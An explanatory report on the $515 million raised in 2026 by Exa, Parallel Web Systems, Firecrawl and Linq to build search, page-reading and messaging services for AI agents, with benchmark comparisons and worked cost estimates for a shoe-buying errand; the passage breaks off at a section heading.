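# The $515 million raised in 2026 to build internet services for AI agents

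## Who raised the $515 million, and for what

In late November 2026 the trade publication PYMNTS reported that four startups had raised a combined $515 million during the year to build internet services for AI agents, programs that search, read, send messages and buy things on people's behalf. Exa and Parallel Web Systems sell web search. Firecrawl turns web pages into text that a program can use, and Linq lets agents text and phone people. PYMNTS called the result a "parallel internet". It argued that today's search engines, browsers and phone lines are built for a person reading a screen, while agents search and read faster and in far greater volume.

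An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to finish a task for someone through a series of actions, such as searching or paying. The language model only produces text. The program around it checks that text for requests, such as a search for a product, carries out each one, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or money.

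Many of those actions go through an API, an interface that lets one program use another's services. For a search, the agent sends the search terms and the number of results to return. Both the request and the returned data follow a fixed format, and the data comes without page layout, adverts or buttons. The provider usually bills per request, and whoever built the agent pays. PYMNTS's *Parallel Web Systems Raises $100 Million for Agentic AI Efforts* (2026) quotes Parallel's summary of this arrangement: "Agents are our users. AI-native builders are our customers."

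### Why services for people may suit agents badly

Agents can use the ordinary web by opening a browser, loading a page and clicking on things, and Linq itself sells computers for this. The case for special services therefore depends on the ordinary web being slow, expensive or unreliable for agents, and each of its proponents points to a different problem.

Harvey, which sells AI for legal work and is a customer of Parallel, wants to decide which websites its agents consult when they search. Its president, Gabe Pereyra, says this is not a simple matter of "giving the models google search", according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-Twitter CEO’s AI Startup Raises Funds at $2 Billion Valuation*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. Agents also have trouble reading information that is scattered across many sources. Firecrawl gives the example of an agent researching a company. The agent can read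 the company's website, but financial data, filings and specialised datasets each sit behind a separate API with its own prices and format. A developer must build and maintain a connection to each API or do without its data.

An agent also needs a way to reach its owner, the person it works for. Linq's chief executive, Elliott Potter, says every team he met that was building an agent found that users would not download another app. In Business Alabama's *Birmingham communications startup raises $20M in Series A funding*, he argues that agents should communicate through people's text threads instead.

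Payment systems may be the internet services least suited to agents. Transfers over ACH, the network that moves money between American bank accounts, take days to settle, and card networks charge high fees. Anti-fraud systems also flag activity that looks non-human, as an agent's does. a16z crypto's *Investing in Catena Part II* adds that no standard exists for proving an agent's identity or enforcing a spending limit, so businesses either give an agent direct access to their accounts or improvise.

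These claims are plausible, but they all come from people with something to sell or a stake to defend. The payment argument, for instance, is an investor's explanation of why it put money into Catena, a startup in that field. Almost nobody in this group offers a measurement. Firecrawl reports that in its internal evaluations, agents using its new library of sources scored 21 percent higher on answer quality than agents using built-in web tools. But Firecrawl was testing its own product against other tools for agents, so the result is weak evidence of how badly an agent would do with the services that people use.

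"Parallel internet" is also an overstatement, because the four companies are building something closer to a new layer between agents and the existing internet. The search and reading companies draw largely on the same websites that people visit. Linq's messages travel over Apple's messaging service and ordinary phone networks. In Linq's November announcement, Potter describes his customers' products as agents that "use human tools to do human work". The nearest thing to a separate internet is Firecrawl's set of paid agreements with data owners, which give agents access to material they could not reach by browsing.

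Some figures are available on how heavily agents already use the web. According to PYMNTS, Exa handles 2 billion requests a month, or about 770 a second, but one task can generate many requests. Linq cites two figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites: more than half of internet traffic is no longer human, and requests from AI agents on Cloudflare's network rose more than 1,700% in a year. Neither figure gives the agents' share of traffic, because non-human traffic includes search-engine crawlers and spam bots, and growth that large can start from very little.

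### The four rounds

A funding round is one sale of a startup's shares to investors. Successive rounds are called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and often takes a seat on the board, as Sequoia Capital did at Parallel and Andreessen Horowitz did at Linq. The company's valuation is the value of all its shares at the price the new investors paid. Parallel sold $100 million of shares at a valuation of $2 billion. If the $2 billion includes the new cash, as announced valuations usually do, the buyers got 5% of the company. On the same assumption, Exa's investors got about 11%.

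| Company | Main product | Announced (2026) | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Web Systems | Web search and research for agents | April 29 | Series B | $100 million | Sequoia Capital | $2 billion |
| Exa | Search engine for AI | May 20 | Series C | $250 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $2.2 billion |
| Firecrawl | Web page extraction and a library of data sources | September 22 | Series B | $75 million | Smash Capital | not known |
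| Linq | Texting and calling for agents | November 18 | Series B (trade press) | $90 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $1 billion (trade press) |
| **Total** | | | | **$515 million** | | |

The openly readable part of the PYMNTS report gives only the total, so this breakdown is an inference from the companies' announcements. It is fairly safe because the four amounts add up to exactly $515 million. The four companies' announced total for 2026 is $535 million, because Linq also announced a $20 million Series A on February 2, led by the venture firm TQ Ventures (Blasting News, 2026). PYMNTS presumably counted only each company's latest round.

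Exa accounts for nearly half of the money. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen-Backed AI Search Startup Exa Valued at $2.2 Billion* (2026) notes that the San Francisco company had raised $85 million at a $700 million valuation the previous fall, so its valuation roughly tripled in well under a year. Exa's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirms the size of the 2026 round and the new valuation, and lists the participating existing investors as Benchmark, Lightspeed and Y Combinator. Exa intends to spend the money on its search infrastructure. Verdict reports that over 5,000 companies use Exa, including the coding-tool maker Cursor and the marketing-software firm HubSpot.

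Parallel raised its new $100 million in a Series B at a $2 billion valuation, according to the company's own release, Parallel Web Systems' *Parallel Raises at $2 Billion Valuation to Scale Web Infrastructure for Agents* (2026). In April, PYMNTS wrongly reported the round as a Series A at a $740 million valuation. That valuation is from November 2025, when Parallel sold an earlier $100 million of shares, as Hindustan Times reports. Parallel says it has raised $230 million in total, which leaves $30 million from before both rounds.

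Parag Agrawal, who ran Twitter until Elon Musk bought it in 2022, founded Parallel because he expected agents to use the web far more than people do. In the release, he predicts they will use it "a thousand times more". The company had about 50 employees when he made that forecast. Parallel plans to spend the new money on a bigger web index (a stored, searchable copy of web pages), sales and marketing staff, and ways to give publishers a share when AI systems use their content.

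Firecrawl similarly plans to use its $75 million to widen the coverage of Alexandria, its new library of sources, and to pay the researchers, publishers and data providers who contribute to it. Part of the round should therefore go to these contributors, but the company has not announced how much. Its Series A a year earlier raised 81 million reais, or roughly $15 million at the exchange rate in Exame's *Startup de IA capta R$ 400 milhões para criar biblioteca global* (2026). Firecrawl has more than 1.5 million developers and 150,000 companies as users, according to the same article. Not all of them are necessarily paying customers, because Firecrawl offers open-source software that anyone may run for free.

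Of these companies, Linq has changed its business the most. Former executives of Shipt, an American delivery company, founded it, and its first product was a digital business card. In 2025 it launched an API for sending messages through Apple's iMessage, which led to its agent business. The November money is for more messaging capacity and newer products, including voice calls.

Linq's $1 billion valuation is probably right, but it is the least well sourced in the table. Linq named neither a series nor a valuation in its release. *Linq Raises $90 Million in Series B Led by Andreessen Horowitz* (Chaturvedi, 2026), an article on a small trade site, gives both and says the company disclosed the $1 billion figure. In Taiwan, *a16z 領投 9,000 萬美元 AI 通訊新創 Linq 晉升獨角獸* (葉, 2026) also reported a valuation above $1 billion, but it drew on foreign press coverage, so this may be the same claim repeated.

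Andreessen Horowitz led the Exa and Linq rounds, which together raised $340 million, about two-thirds of the $515 million. Other firms also invested in both rounds, so Andreessen Horowitz put in less than $340 million itself, but nobody has published the exact amount. As lead investor, it set the price of both rounds. Its cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, is also the source of the argument about payments, so readers who see the same case for agent infrastructure in several places may be hearing it from one firm.

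### What the total leaves out

The $515 million is the total raised by four companies that PYMNTS picked, so it doesn't measure the size of the sector. It excludes Tavily, which competes with Exa and Parallel in search. It also excludes Catena, and none of the four companies has payments as its main business, although buying things is much of what people expect agents to do. The total also leaves out money raised in earlier years, such as Parallel's first $130 million, and whatever large technology companies spend on similar services of their own.

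The $515 million also excludes money raised by companies that make the agents. Instinct, whose personal assistant shops and books travel for its users, raised $1 billion in a single round in September 2026, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. That is nearly twice what the four companies raised together. Instinct is a possible buyer of search, reading and messaging services rather than a seller.

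### One errand, from search to mistake

Suppose someone asks their agent to buy running shoes for under $120. People already delegate errands like this. DoorDash, the American delivery company, uses Linq to let customers find food, fill a cart and check out in a single text thread. Instinct's users reach their agent by text, WhatsApp or phone, and its founder, Noah Shinn, says the purchases it makes for them are approaching an annual rate of $1 billion. That figure is the value of the goods and bookings, not Instinct's revenue. Globes reports that about half of it is travel.

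The errand runs like this:

1. The agent searches. It sends a query to a service such as Exa or Parallel and gets back a list of pages that may offer suitable shoes.
2. It reads the pages, perhaps through Firecrawl, and picks out the price, the sizes in stock and the cost of delivery. Some shops try to keep such programs out, and some site owners want payment.
3. It texts its owner through a service such as Linq, proposes one pair at one price, and waits for a yes.
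4. It places the order and pays. For this it needs the shop's cooperation, or at least a checkout that does not reject it as a bot.
5. Something turns out to be wrong. The shoes are the wrong size, say, or delivery took the total to $131, and somebody has to bear the loss. Wells Fargo, the American bank, has already given its answer for its own customers: it holds them responsible for agents that act on their behalf, PYMNTS reports.

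Mistakes can enter before the fifth step. The search service may hold last month's price, the reading service may miss the line about delivery, and the owner may approve a message that leaves it out. The errand as a whole is also less reliable than any single step. If each of the first four steps went right 95% of the time, and failures were independent, all four would go right about 81% of the time.

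## Searching the web for an agent

The errand starts with a search for pages that sell running shoes under $120. A person would type a few words and refine them after seeing the results. An agent can include more detail in its first request, because its owner may already have told it the shoe size, the country and the kind of running.

### From query to excerpts

Parallel splits the request into two parts. The agent writes an objective, a sentence or two describing what it is looking for, and one to three short keyword queries. For the shoes, the objective might be "Find US shops selling men's cushioned road-running shoes in size 10 for under $120", and one of the keyword queries might be "men's road running shoes size 10". Parallel warns developers that the most common mistake in testing its service is to paste the same raw question into both parts.

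Exa takes one query in ordinary language. Its guide gives "Latest news on EU battery policy" as specific enough and "news" as too vague. Exa notes that a more expensive search mode cannot fix a vague query. It advises developers to filter by website or date only when results outside those limits would be useless.

The service then searches its web index for matching pages. It normally doesn't visit any shops at this point, so it can only find what its crawler has already collected. One main method, keyword matching, looks for the query's words in each page and usually gives rare words more weight than common ones. The other uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The service computes an embedding for every page in advance and one for the query when it arrives. A page about "trainers for joggers" can then match a query for running shoes, although the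 two share no words.

A common measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For a query q and a page p, the formula is:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

q · p is the sum of each number in q times the number in the same position in p. The length of q, written |q|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and |p| is the same for p. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

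Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and single numbers rarely have a plain meaning. In this toy example there are only three, standing for running, footwear and low prices:

- The query "cheap running shoes" is q = (2, 2, 1), with length 3.
- Page A, a shop's sale of running shoes, is a = (2, 1, 2), with length 3.
- Page B, a marathon training plan, is b = (4, 0, 0), with length 4.

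For page A, q · a = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. For page B, q · b is also 8, but the cosine is 8 / (3 × 4) = 0.67, so page A ranks first. Without the division by length, the pages would tie, because page B has enough about running to make up for having nothing about shoes.

A page selling a $115 shoe and a page selling a $125 shoe would get almost the same embedding, so an agent cannot use cosine similarity to enforce a budget and has to check the price itself.

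Which method works better depends on the query. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, explains in *Metered Search for AI Agents* that keywords suit obvious lookups, such as a person's name plus "LinkedIn", while embeddings suit vague queries and those with many qualifiers. Tamasevicius (2026), who writes for Exa's competitor Decodo, says in *Best Exa Alternatives For AI Agents* that keywords also suit product names and stock codes. The shoe errand needs both methods. Embeddings help the agent find cushioned shoes, and once it has picked a model, keywords help it find shops that stock it. Exa's default mode, Auto, combines several methods.

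After matching, the service ranks the candidates and cuts the best pages down to excerpts. Shortening the pages saves money because the developer pays for every token sent to the model, and the agent resends the whole conversation at each turn. A long excerpt from the first search adds to the bill at every later turn, though model providers usually charge less for text they have already processed.

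Exa addresses this with Dynamic Highlights, a feature that picks passages across all the results together, giving more room to useful pages and dropping repeated information. Exa says this saves 95% of the tokens in the full pages, according to Sutter (2026), in *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks*. When Exa tested a preview version on complete agent runs, the saving was smaller, at about 30% of tokens, and quality rose by 1%.

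### How this differs from search for people

An agent can read every search result, while a person usually opens only a few. Sacra's *Exa for High-Volume AI Retrieval* describes a team that runs 5,000 queries a day, collects 50,000 to 100,000 results and goes through every page. About 80% pass its relevance filters. The team also needs the full text so its agents can compare new pages with earlier versions. Exa lets its largest customers request up to 1,000 results per search.

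Agent search also has a different source of income. Ordinary search engines make their money from advertising, and Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *Search Wars* that the results serve marketers more than readers. All four writers work at Andreessen Horowitz, which later led Exa's funding round. Exa has no adverts and charges for each request. That removes the incentive to favour marketers but adds a weaker bad incentive, since a service that bills per request earns more when its first answer is poor and the agent has to search again.

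Parallel's main argument is that it ranks pages by how much useful information they hold for an agent's next action. Search engines for people learn partly from clicks, and a click mostly shows that a title looked promising. If Parallel's ranking works, an agent should need fewer searches, and Parallel claims that two precise searches with its service beat three weaker ones elsewhere.

A test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives some independent support to the claim about cost. The firm ran the same agent with two of Parallel's search modes. The model used about 339,000 tokens per task with Basic, the cheaper mode, and about 169,000 with Advanced, and the total cost fell from 11 cents to 8.4 cents. But Advanced also searches in several steps and compresses its excerpts more, so the test does not show how much of the saving comes from ranking.

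### What Exa and Parallel sell

Exa now recommends three search modes. Lite is the cheapest and returns only stored copies of pages. Auto uses more computing power to find and rank candidates, and it can fetch a fresh copy when the stored one is too old. Deep writes several variations of the query, runs them at once and returns a structured answer with citations. All three search Exa's own index, which its crawler fills.

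By Exa's count, that index has grown quickly, from over 500 billion web addresses tracked in May to 2 trillion in October. But Exa serves only 100 billion pages, or one for every 20 addresses it tracks. The rest may be duplicates, dead links or pages nobody would want, so the larger number is a poor measure of coverage. For the shoes, a better figure is the 1.27 billion shop listings with prices and availability that TrustList's *Exa 3.0* (2026) mentions.

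Parallel also runs its own crawler and index, which holds "billions of pages". It sells four search modes. Turbo and Fast return quick results for voice, chat and agents that search often. Basic gives longer excerpts, and Advanced runs several searches, using the results of one to guide the next, before it answers.

Both companies also sell slower research services, which do the searching and reading themselves and deliver a finished result:

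- Exa Agent costs between 1.2 cents and $1 per run at fixed levels of effort. Its highest setting, Ultra, takes from five minutes to three hours and bills by use, with a default limit of $20 per run.
- Exa's Websets builds lists, such as companies that meet certain criteria, and checks each entry.
- Parallel's Task API charges by the run, however many facts the customer asks for, and doesn't charge for failed runs. FindAll, its list builder, charges a fixed fee plus an amount for each match.

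Sacra's *Speed to market in AI search* gives the example of Manus, a general-purpose agent that uses Parallel to map out a problem, work through the subtopics and assemble tables and reports over 10 to 15 minutes. Shopping for a pair of shoes would not need such lengthy research.

Two smaller products fit the errand better. Exa's Monitors repeat a search on a schedule for $2 per 1,000 requests, so an agent could use them to watch for a price drop. Parallel's Decisions API searches the web to answer yes/no or multiple-choice questions within a second, and cites a source for each answer. It costs $1 per 1,000 calls (Parallel, 2026). An agent could use it to ask whether a shop has a shoe in size 10, but should still check the shop's page before paying.

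### Own index, resold results or built-in search

Developers can buy search in three main ways. They can use a company with its own index, such as Exa, Parallel or Brave. They can use a reseller, which sends the query to an existing engine such as Google and returns the results. Or they can turn on the search that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build into their models.

| Service | List price per 1,000 requests | Stated delay |
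|---|---|---|
| Parallel Turbo | $1 | 0.2 seconds |
| Parallel Fast | $1 | 0.7 seconds |
| Parallel Basic | $5 | 1 second |
| Parallel Advanced | $5 | 3 seconds |
| Exa Lite | $4 | 0.2 to 1 second |
| Exa Auto | $7 | 0.2 to 1 second |
| Exa Deep | $12 | 4 to 15 seconds |
| Octen | $1 | 0.06 seconds |
| Tavily, basic search | $5 to $8 | – |
| SerpApi (resells Google results) | about $25 | 2.4 seconds |
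| OpenAI's built-in search | $10, plus tokens | – |

The Exa and Parallel prices cover up to ten results per request, and each further result costs a tenth of a cent. Exa's range of delays applies to its ordinary search as a whole, and the figure for Deep comes from a July version of Exa's *Pricing*. Octen is a newcomer, and its numbers come from its founder, who formerly led AI search at Alibaba Cloud, in Product Hunt's *Octen*. The SerpApi figures are the least reliable in the table because they come from a comparison site, Syftly, whose *Best web search API for AI agents* last checked them in June.

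Real delays can be longer than the companies state. In August, Artificial Analysis measured 1.03 seconds for Parallel Basic, almost exactly as stated, but Turbo and Exa Auto were slower than stated, at 0.51 and 2.10 seconds. Exa has since released a new version. Its stated delays also apply only when it already has a copy of the page, and fetching a fresh one takes extra time.

A company with its own index controls how often it revisits pages, how it ranks them and what it sends to the model. Exa claims that this is why companies that resell another engine's results cannot compete on quality, speed or cost. Exa has an obvious interest in saying so, but resellers do depend on a supplier that can cut them off. Microsoft closed its public Bing search API in 2025 and steered developers towards a paid product for building agents, as Cui and colleagues describe. Resellers also face lawsuits over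 copied results. Their advantage is that they offer results developers already know, from an engine that has been collecting pages for decades.

Some suppliers are hard to classify. Sacra's *Tavily turns search into evidence* calls Tavily an aggregator that turns web results into text a model can use immediately. Cui and colleagues, however, say Tavily crawls the web itself and uses a model to predict which pages need another visit. A buyer who cares where results come from should ask the supplier.

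Built-in search is the easiest to set up. Tamasevicius, who has an interest in selling a separate service, concedes that it is often enough for a chat answer. But the developer gives up control. As Artificial Analysis explains, OpenAI decides when and how often its tool searches, and it bills the returned text as input tokens on top of the $10. Anthropic and Google set their own prices. A developer who switches to another company's model also has to change the search.

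The choice of search supplier is fairly easy to reverse. Google lets customers connect its Gemini models to Exa's search or Parallel's. Cloudflare's *Introducing Web Search API* (2026) describes a single interface that offers Exa and two smaller rivals, Linkup and Ceramic, at their list prices. An agent that uses this interface can switch suppliers by changing one word in its request. This is useful because prices change quickly. Parallel's cheapest search cost $5 per 1,000 requests in May and now costs $1.

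### Tests of search quality

A natural test is to give an agent hard questions and count the right answers. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find. Human experts solve only about 25% of them within two hours, according to Cui and colleagues. But the score measures the whole agent, so a good result may come from a capable model or a good search service.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) separates the effect of the search method from that of the model by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It has 830 questions. Some documents contain human-verified evidence for an answer, and others look relevant but don't help. Every agent searches the same documents, so researchers can change either the search method or the model while keeping the other the same.

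An agent's results depend on its model as well as its search method. *CAFE* (August 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open model, which gave exactly the right answer to 4.4% of the questions. After three kinds of training, the best version reached 7.7%. The search method stayed the same, so the improvement came from the model. Better search alone is unlikely to make an agent succeed if it does not know what to look for or when it has found it.

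Other researchers use the same collection to test search methods. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) compares keyword and embedding search with an agent that searches the files using ordinary terminal commands and no index. *CORE* (2026) also uses a much larger collection, of about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles. These tests are good for studying methods, but they leave out much of what a customer of Exa or Parallel pays for, such as the size of the index and how often the company updates it.

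The Artificial Analysis Search Index is the most useful independent test for comparing the products themselves. It gives OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna the same 1,700 tasks each time and changes only the search service. The model gets up to 10 results per search and 25 turns per task. The score is the average of three parts: 900 research questions that often need a list as the answer, 200 hard BrowseComp questions, and 600 factual questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private. Artificial Analysis also removes pages that leak the answers.

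These are some of the results that Artificial Analysis published on September 22:

| Service | Score | Search and model cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (medium) | 80 | 7.0 cents | 27 seconds |
| Octen (highlights) | 77 | 2.4 cents | 15 seconds |
| Parallel Advanced | 75 | 5.9 cents | 41 seconds |
| Brave (LLM context) | 75 | 7.9 cents | 22 seconds |
| Exa Auto | 74 | 8.3 cents | 31 seconds |
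| Firecrawl | 73 | 4.3 cents | 61 seconds |
| Parallel Basic | 73 | 6.7 cents | 26 seconds |
| Exa Instant (older mode) | 68 | 9.4 cents | 18 seconds |
| No search | 33 | 0.3 cents | 20 seconds |

Even the weakest search service in the table more than doubled the model's score. The differences between the services are much smaller. On 200 BrowseComp questions, chance alone can easily move a score by three points, so a one-point lead, such as 75 over 74, is no reason to prefer one service to another.

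Costs vary more than quality, and the price per request is a poor guide to the total cost of a task. In the August round, Exa's older Fast mode answered each query in less than half the time Auto took. But the agent needed 11.2 searches per task instead of 9.4 and read more text, so a task cost 16 cents with Fast and 13 cents with Auto. A lower-priced mode does sometimes save money. At the end of August, Artificial Analysis gave Parallel's $1 Fast mode the same score, 73, as its $5 Basic mode.

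The ranking changes within weeks. In August, Parallel (2026) announced that it ranked first. By August 31, Perplexity had overtaken it, 80 points to 75. On November 27, scores on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranged from 68 to 86. The top service cost 3.7 cents per task, while another scored 82 for 1.4 cents. The best BrowseComp score had reached 94%, which leaves little room to distinguish strong services on that part of the test.

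Other tests have different winners. Keenable's *No single search API wins every AI benchmark* lists several, including one by the research firm AIMultiple that put Brave narrowly ahead of Firecrawl on 100 queries. Keenable also sells search, but its list doesn't favor its own product. The search engine Ecosia tested Exa, Parallel, Tavily and Brave, found their quality about the same, and chose a provider based on service, price and help with integration, according to Sacra's *AI search APIs as interchangeable infrastructure*.

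There is more reason to be cautious about the vendors' own tests. In October Exa compared its new version with Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on eight benchmarks and came first on all of them. On BrowseComp it scored 91.8%, only 0.3 points ahead of Perplexity. One of its clearest leads, 42.0% against 37.2%, was on ATLAS, a benchmark that Exa itself published.

Parallel ran its tests on September 9, before Exa's new version came out. With an expensive model, Parallel Advanced scored 74% on BrowseComp, Exa Auto 70% and Tavily 66%. Parallel used only 50 questions, so it beat Exa by two. The difference in cost is more impressive, at about 40 cents per question for Parallel Advanced and 97 cents for Exa. Parallel also published its loss on WideSearch, where an agent has to fill a table with facts from many pages. With a cheap model, Exa Auto scored 53% on that test and Parallel Fast 45.5%.

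Exa scored 70% on BrowseComp in Parallel's test and 91.8% in its own test a month later. The two tests used different models, versions of Exa and numbers of questions, so scores are only comparable within one test. Brave has also published a test, in which its own service came first and Perplexity last. PPC Land points out that Brave did not disclose in detail how it chose the queries.

A bigger problem for someone buying shoes is that these tests all use mostly questions with settled answers. A news benchmark with 300 private questions comes closest to testing for fresh information, and Parallel Turbo got 71.3% of them right, according to Hugging Face's *Parallel (mode=turbo)*. A buyer who needs current prices will have to run their own test.

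### How search fails

The most likely failure on this errand is an old price. A price from Exa Lite is only as recent as the stored copy of the page. Tamasevicius warns that other Exa services can also return copies that are hours old, unless the developer changes a setting called maxAgeHours. When it is set to 24, Exa fetches the page again if its copy is more than a day old, and when it is set to 0, Exa fetches the page every time. Parallel has a similar control. A developer can measure the problem by comparing the search service's prices with the live prices on 50 or 100 product pages and counting the mismatches.

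A price can also be current but meant for another country. *Tavily Alternatives* (Tamasevicius, 2026) explains that Tavily can favour results from a chosen country, but the page text still comes from its index. The agent may quote a price that its owner cannot get, so the test should include some shops that change their prices by location.

Missing results are harder to notice, because a list of ten good pages doesn't show that a better one is missing. Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, measured this for medical research papers by sending the same questions to Exa, Brave, Parallel and Perplexity, restricted to academic sources. Among the first 50 results, the best of the four found 40.3% of the relevant papers. Elicit, the specialised search company he works for, found 60.3%. A company's test of its own product may favour it, but the low score for general search is still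 a warning to anyone who needs a complete list.

Completeness matters less for the shoes, since the owner needs only one good pair. A developer who needs complete results can list pages that a good search should find and count how many appear. Running the same queries through a second service will find more pages. Developers should also log the notices that Exa now sends with its results. If an agent asks for pages from one shop and Exa finds none, Exa searches the whole web instead and adds a notice. An agent that ignores the notice could present another shop's price as the one its owner asked about.

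The third kind of failure is deliberate. Companies already sell tools that track how often ChatGPT and similar products mention a brand, and shops have an incentive to write pages that agents will find. Embeddings make this fairly easy, because a page that keeps repeating "best cushioned running shoe under $120" will have an embedding close to that of the agent's query whether or not the shoe is any good. None of the tests above measures how often such pages mislead agents.

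One way to check whether a shoe recommendation depends on claims by the shoes' sellers or makers is to repeat the task without their pages and see if the recommendation changes. Exa suggests a standard sentence that steers a search towards official sources, but advises against using it for product questions. That makes sense, because a shop's page is the best source for a shoe's price but one of the worst for its quality.

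### What the search costs

Tamasevicius estimates that one task can trigger 5 to 15 requests, because the agent rewrites its query, searches again and opens pages. If the shoe errand takes six searches and three fresh page fetches, the three fetches cost a total of 0.3 cents at list prices with either Exa or Parallel. Searches and fetches together cost 0.9 cents with Parallel Fast, 2.7 cents with Exa Lite and 4.5 cents with Exa Auto. Six searches with OpenAI's built-in tool cost 6 cents before tokens. Judging by the September results, the model's input and output tokens add perhaps 1 or 2 cents if the model is cheap.

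Someone building an agent for personal use may pay nothing, because Parallel gives new users up to 80,000 free searches and Exa gives $10 of credit a month. A company running a million errands a month would pay about $9,000 with Parallel Fast or $45,000 with Exa Auto, so it has good reason to test whether the cheaper service meets its needs.

Even at the higher price, search costs less than 0.05% of the price of a $120 pair of shoes. But if the agent misses a delivery charge and the total comes to $131, the $11 over budget would cover the searches and page fetches for more than 240 errands with Exa Auto. The three fresh page fetches pay for themselves if they prevent one such mistake in about 3,700 errands.

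## Turning web pages into text an agent can use

After the search, the agent has a list of addresses and some excerpts, which may leave out the delivery charge or the sizes in stock. To check these details, it has to read the shops' pages. Shops write their pages in HTML, a code that mixes the words on the screen with instructions for displaying them. Developers use the term "scraping" for using a program to fetch a page and extract the useful part.

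Firecrawl sells developers a shared way to get clean text from websites. Its founders first sold a chatbot that answered questions about software documentation, and they kept struggling to get that text themselves. Peffer (2025), the company's chief executive, writes in *We just raised our Series A and shipped /v2* that thousands of developers were solving the same problem separately.

### One shop page, step by step

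Firecrawl's *Advanced Scraping Guide* describes the options for each request. For a page that sells running shoes, the process runs like this:

1. The agent sends Firecrawl the page's address and the output format it wants.
2. Firecrawl loads the page. If scripts fill in the price or the sizes, it runs them in a browser on its own servers and waits for the content to appear. The developer can add up to 50 actions, such as clicking on size 10 or scrolling down.
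3. Firecrawl strips out menus, footers and other parts that repeat across the site.
4. It converts the rest to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, links and tables with a few symbols. Cloudflare (2026) gives the example of a heading that takes about 3 tokens in Markdown and 12 to 15 in HTML. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words in which models read and bill text.)
5. The agent's program adds the text to the conversation and sends it to the model.

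The agent can ask for specific fields instead of the whole text. Firecrawl's "product" format returns the title, price, availability and variants, which it takes from structured data that many shops include in their pages. For anything else, such as the returns policy, the developer lists the fields and Firecrawl uses a language model to fill them in.

Firecrawl's core software is open source, so a developer can run steps 1 to 4 on their own server. But Firecrawl reserves browser actions and rotating proxies, which send requests from changing addresses, for its paid cloud service. A developer who runs the free version can therefore convert pages but needs another way to handle difficult sites, including those that block crawlers.

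### What cleaning saves

Fathima (2026), in *AI Tokens*, counted the tokens in 15 pages before and after Firecrawl cleaned them. The closest to a shoe page was Apple's specifications page for the MacBook Pro, with 169,785 tokens as raw HTML and 11,875 as Markdown. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a list price of $2.50 per million input tokens in April 2026, so reading the page once would cost:

- Raw: 169,785 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 = 42 cents
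- Cleaned: 11,875 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 = 3 cents

Newer models have different prices, but cleaning saves about the same proportion on all of them. The 15 pages together shrank by a factor of 21.5 when measured in GPT tokens, 20.8 in Claude tokens and 22.5 in Gemini tokens. Individual pages varied far more, from a factor of 2.6 for a plain list of news links to 283 for a software company's homepage. Five of the 15 had more than 200,000 tokens as raw HTML, too many for some models to read.

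Fathima writes for Firecrawl and compares it with raw HTML, the weakest alternative. Free software can also remove the code and menus, so the 39 cents is the value of cleaning a page, and Firecrawl accounts for only part of it. Even so, the service is cheap. According to Firecrawl's *Flexible pricing*, the Standard plan costs $83 a month, billed yearly, for 100,000 credits. A basic page takes one credit, or 0.083 cents. The same page costs 0.32 cents on the smallest paid plan, and the first 1,000 pages a month are free.

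A scripted page takes more memory, processing power and time to fetch than a static one. The shop's server sends the text of a static page in its first reply, and a small program can extract it. With a scripted page, the first reply may be mostly program code, so the scraping service has to start a browser, download the scripts, run them, and wait while they request the price and stock from the shop. An AWS Marketplace listing for a ready-made Firecrawl server gives 4 GB of memory as the minimum tested and recommends a larger machine, especially for running several browsers at once.

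Firecrawl charges one credit for either kind of page, so the main difference its customers notice is the delay. They pay extra if the agent needs to control the browser. Firecrawl's *Billing* lists 2 credits per minute if the developer writes the commands and 7 if an AI model works out what to click, with a one-minute minimum.

### How many pages an agent reads

The total depends on how many pages the agent opens. The best-known measurement comes from Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. In *Agentic Search and the Collapse of the Ad-Funded Internet*, Shah (2025) took a public set of about 100,000 real search queries and selected those for which at least 90% of people's clicks went to a single page. Shah then ran the selected queries through research services from companies including Exa, Parallel, OpenAI and Perplexity. The services used 10 to more than 60 pages per query on average.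 Parallel's Ultra setting averaged 62, and the highest count for one query was 146.

Shah counted only the pages that each service cited in its answer, so the services may have opened many more. But a company with its own index can cite a stored copy without visiting the site, so the count is a poor measure of traffic to publishers. Circle still uses it that way, and Shah's article ends by recommending that agents make small payments for content in Circle's currency. The queries also called for research across several sources, and the services write long reports, so an agent with a simpler task, such as looking for shoes, should need fewer pages.

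The table below uses these counts to estimate the cost of the errand if every page is as long as Apple's, the model costs $2.50 per million tokens and reads each page once, and a set of product fields takes 300 tokens. Each figure includes Firecrawl's fee on the Standard plan.

| Pages read | Raw HTML | Cleaned text | Product fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.28 | $0.09 | under $0.01 |
| 10 | $4.25 | $0.31 | $0.02 |
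| 62 | $26.37 | $1.89 | $0.10 |
| 146 | $62.09 | $4.46 | $0.23 |

Reading ten cleaned pages would cost about 31 cents, roughly seven times as much as the six searches and three page fetches with Exa Auto in the previous section. Nearly all of that is the price of the model's input, so a model at a tenth of the price would reduce the total to about 4 cents. Resending the pages in later turns adds to the cost.

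A sensible compromise is to request product fields for all ten pairs and read the full text only for the best two, where delivery and return details matter. That would cost about 8 cents.

### Text, a browser or the shop's own tools

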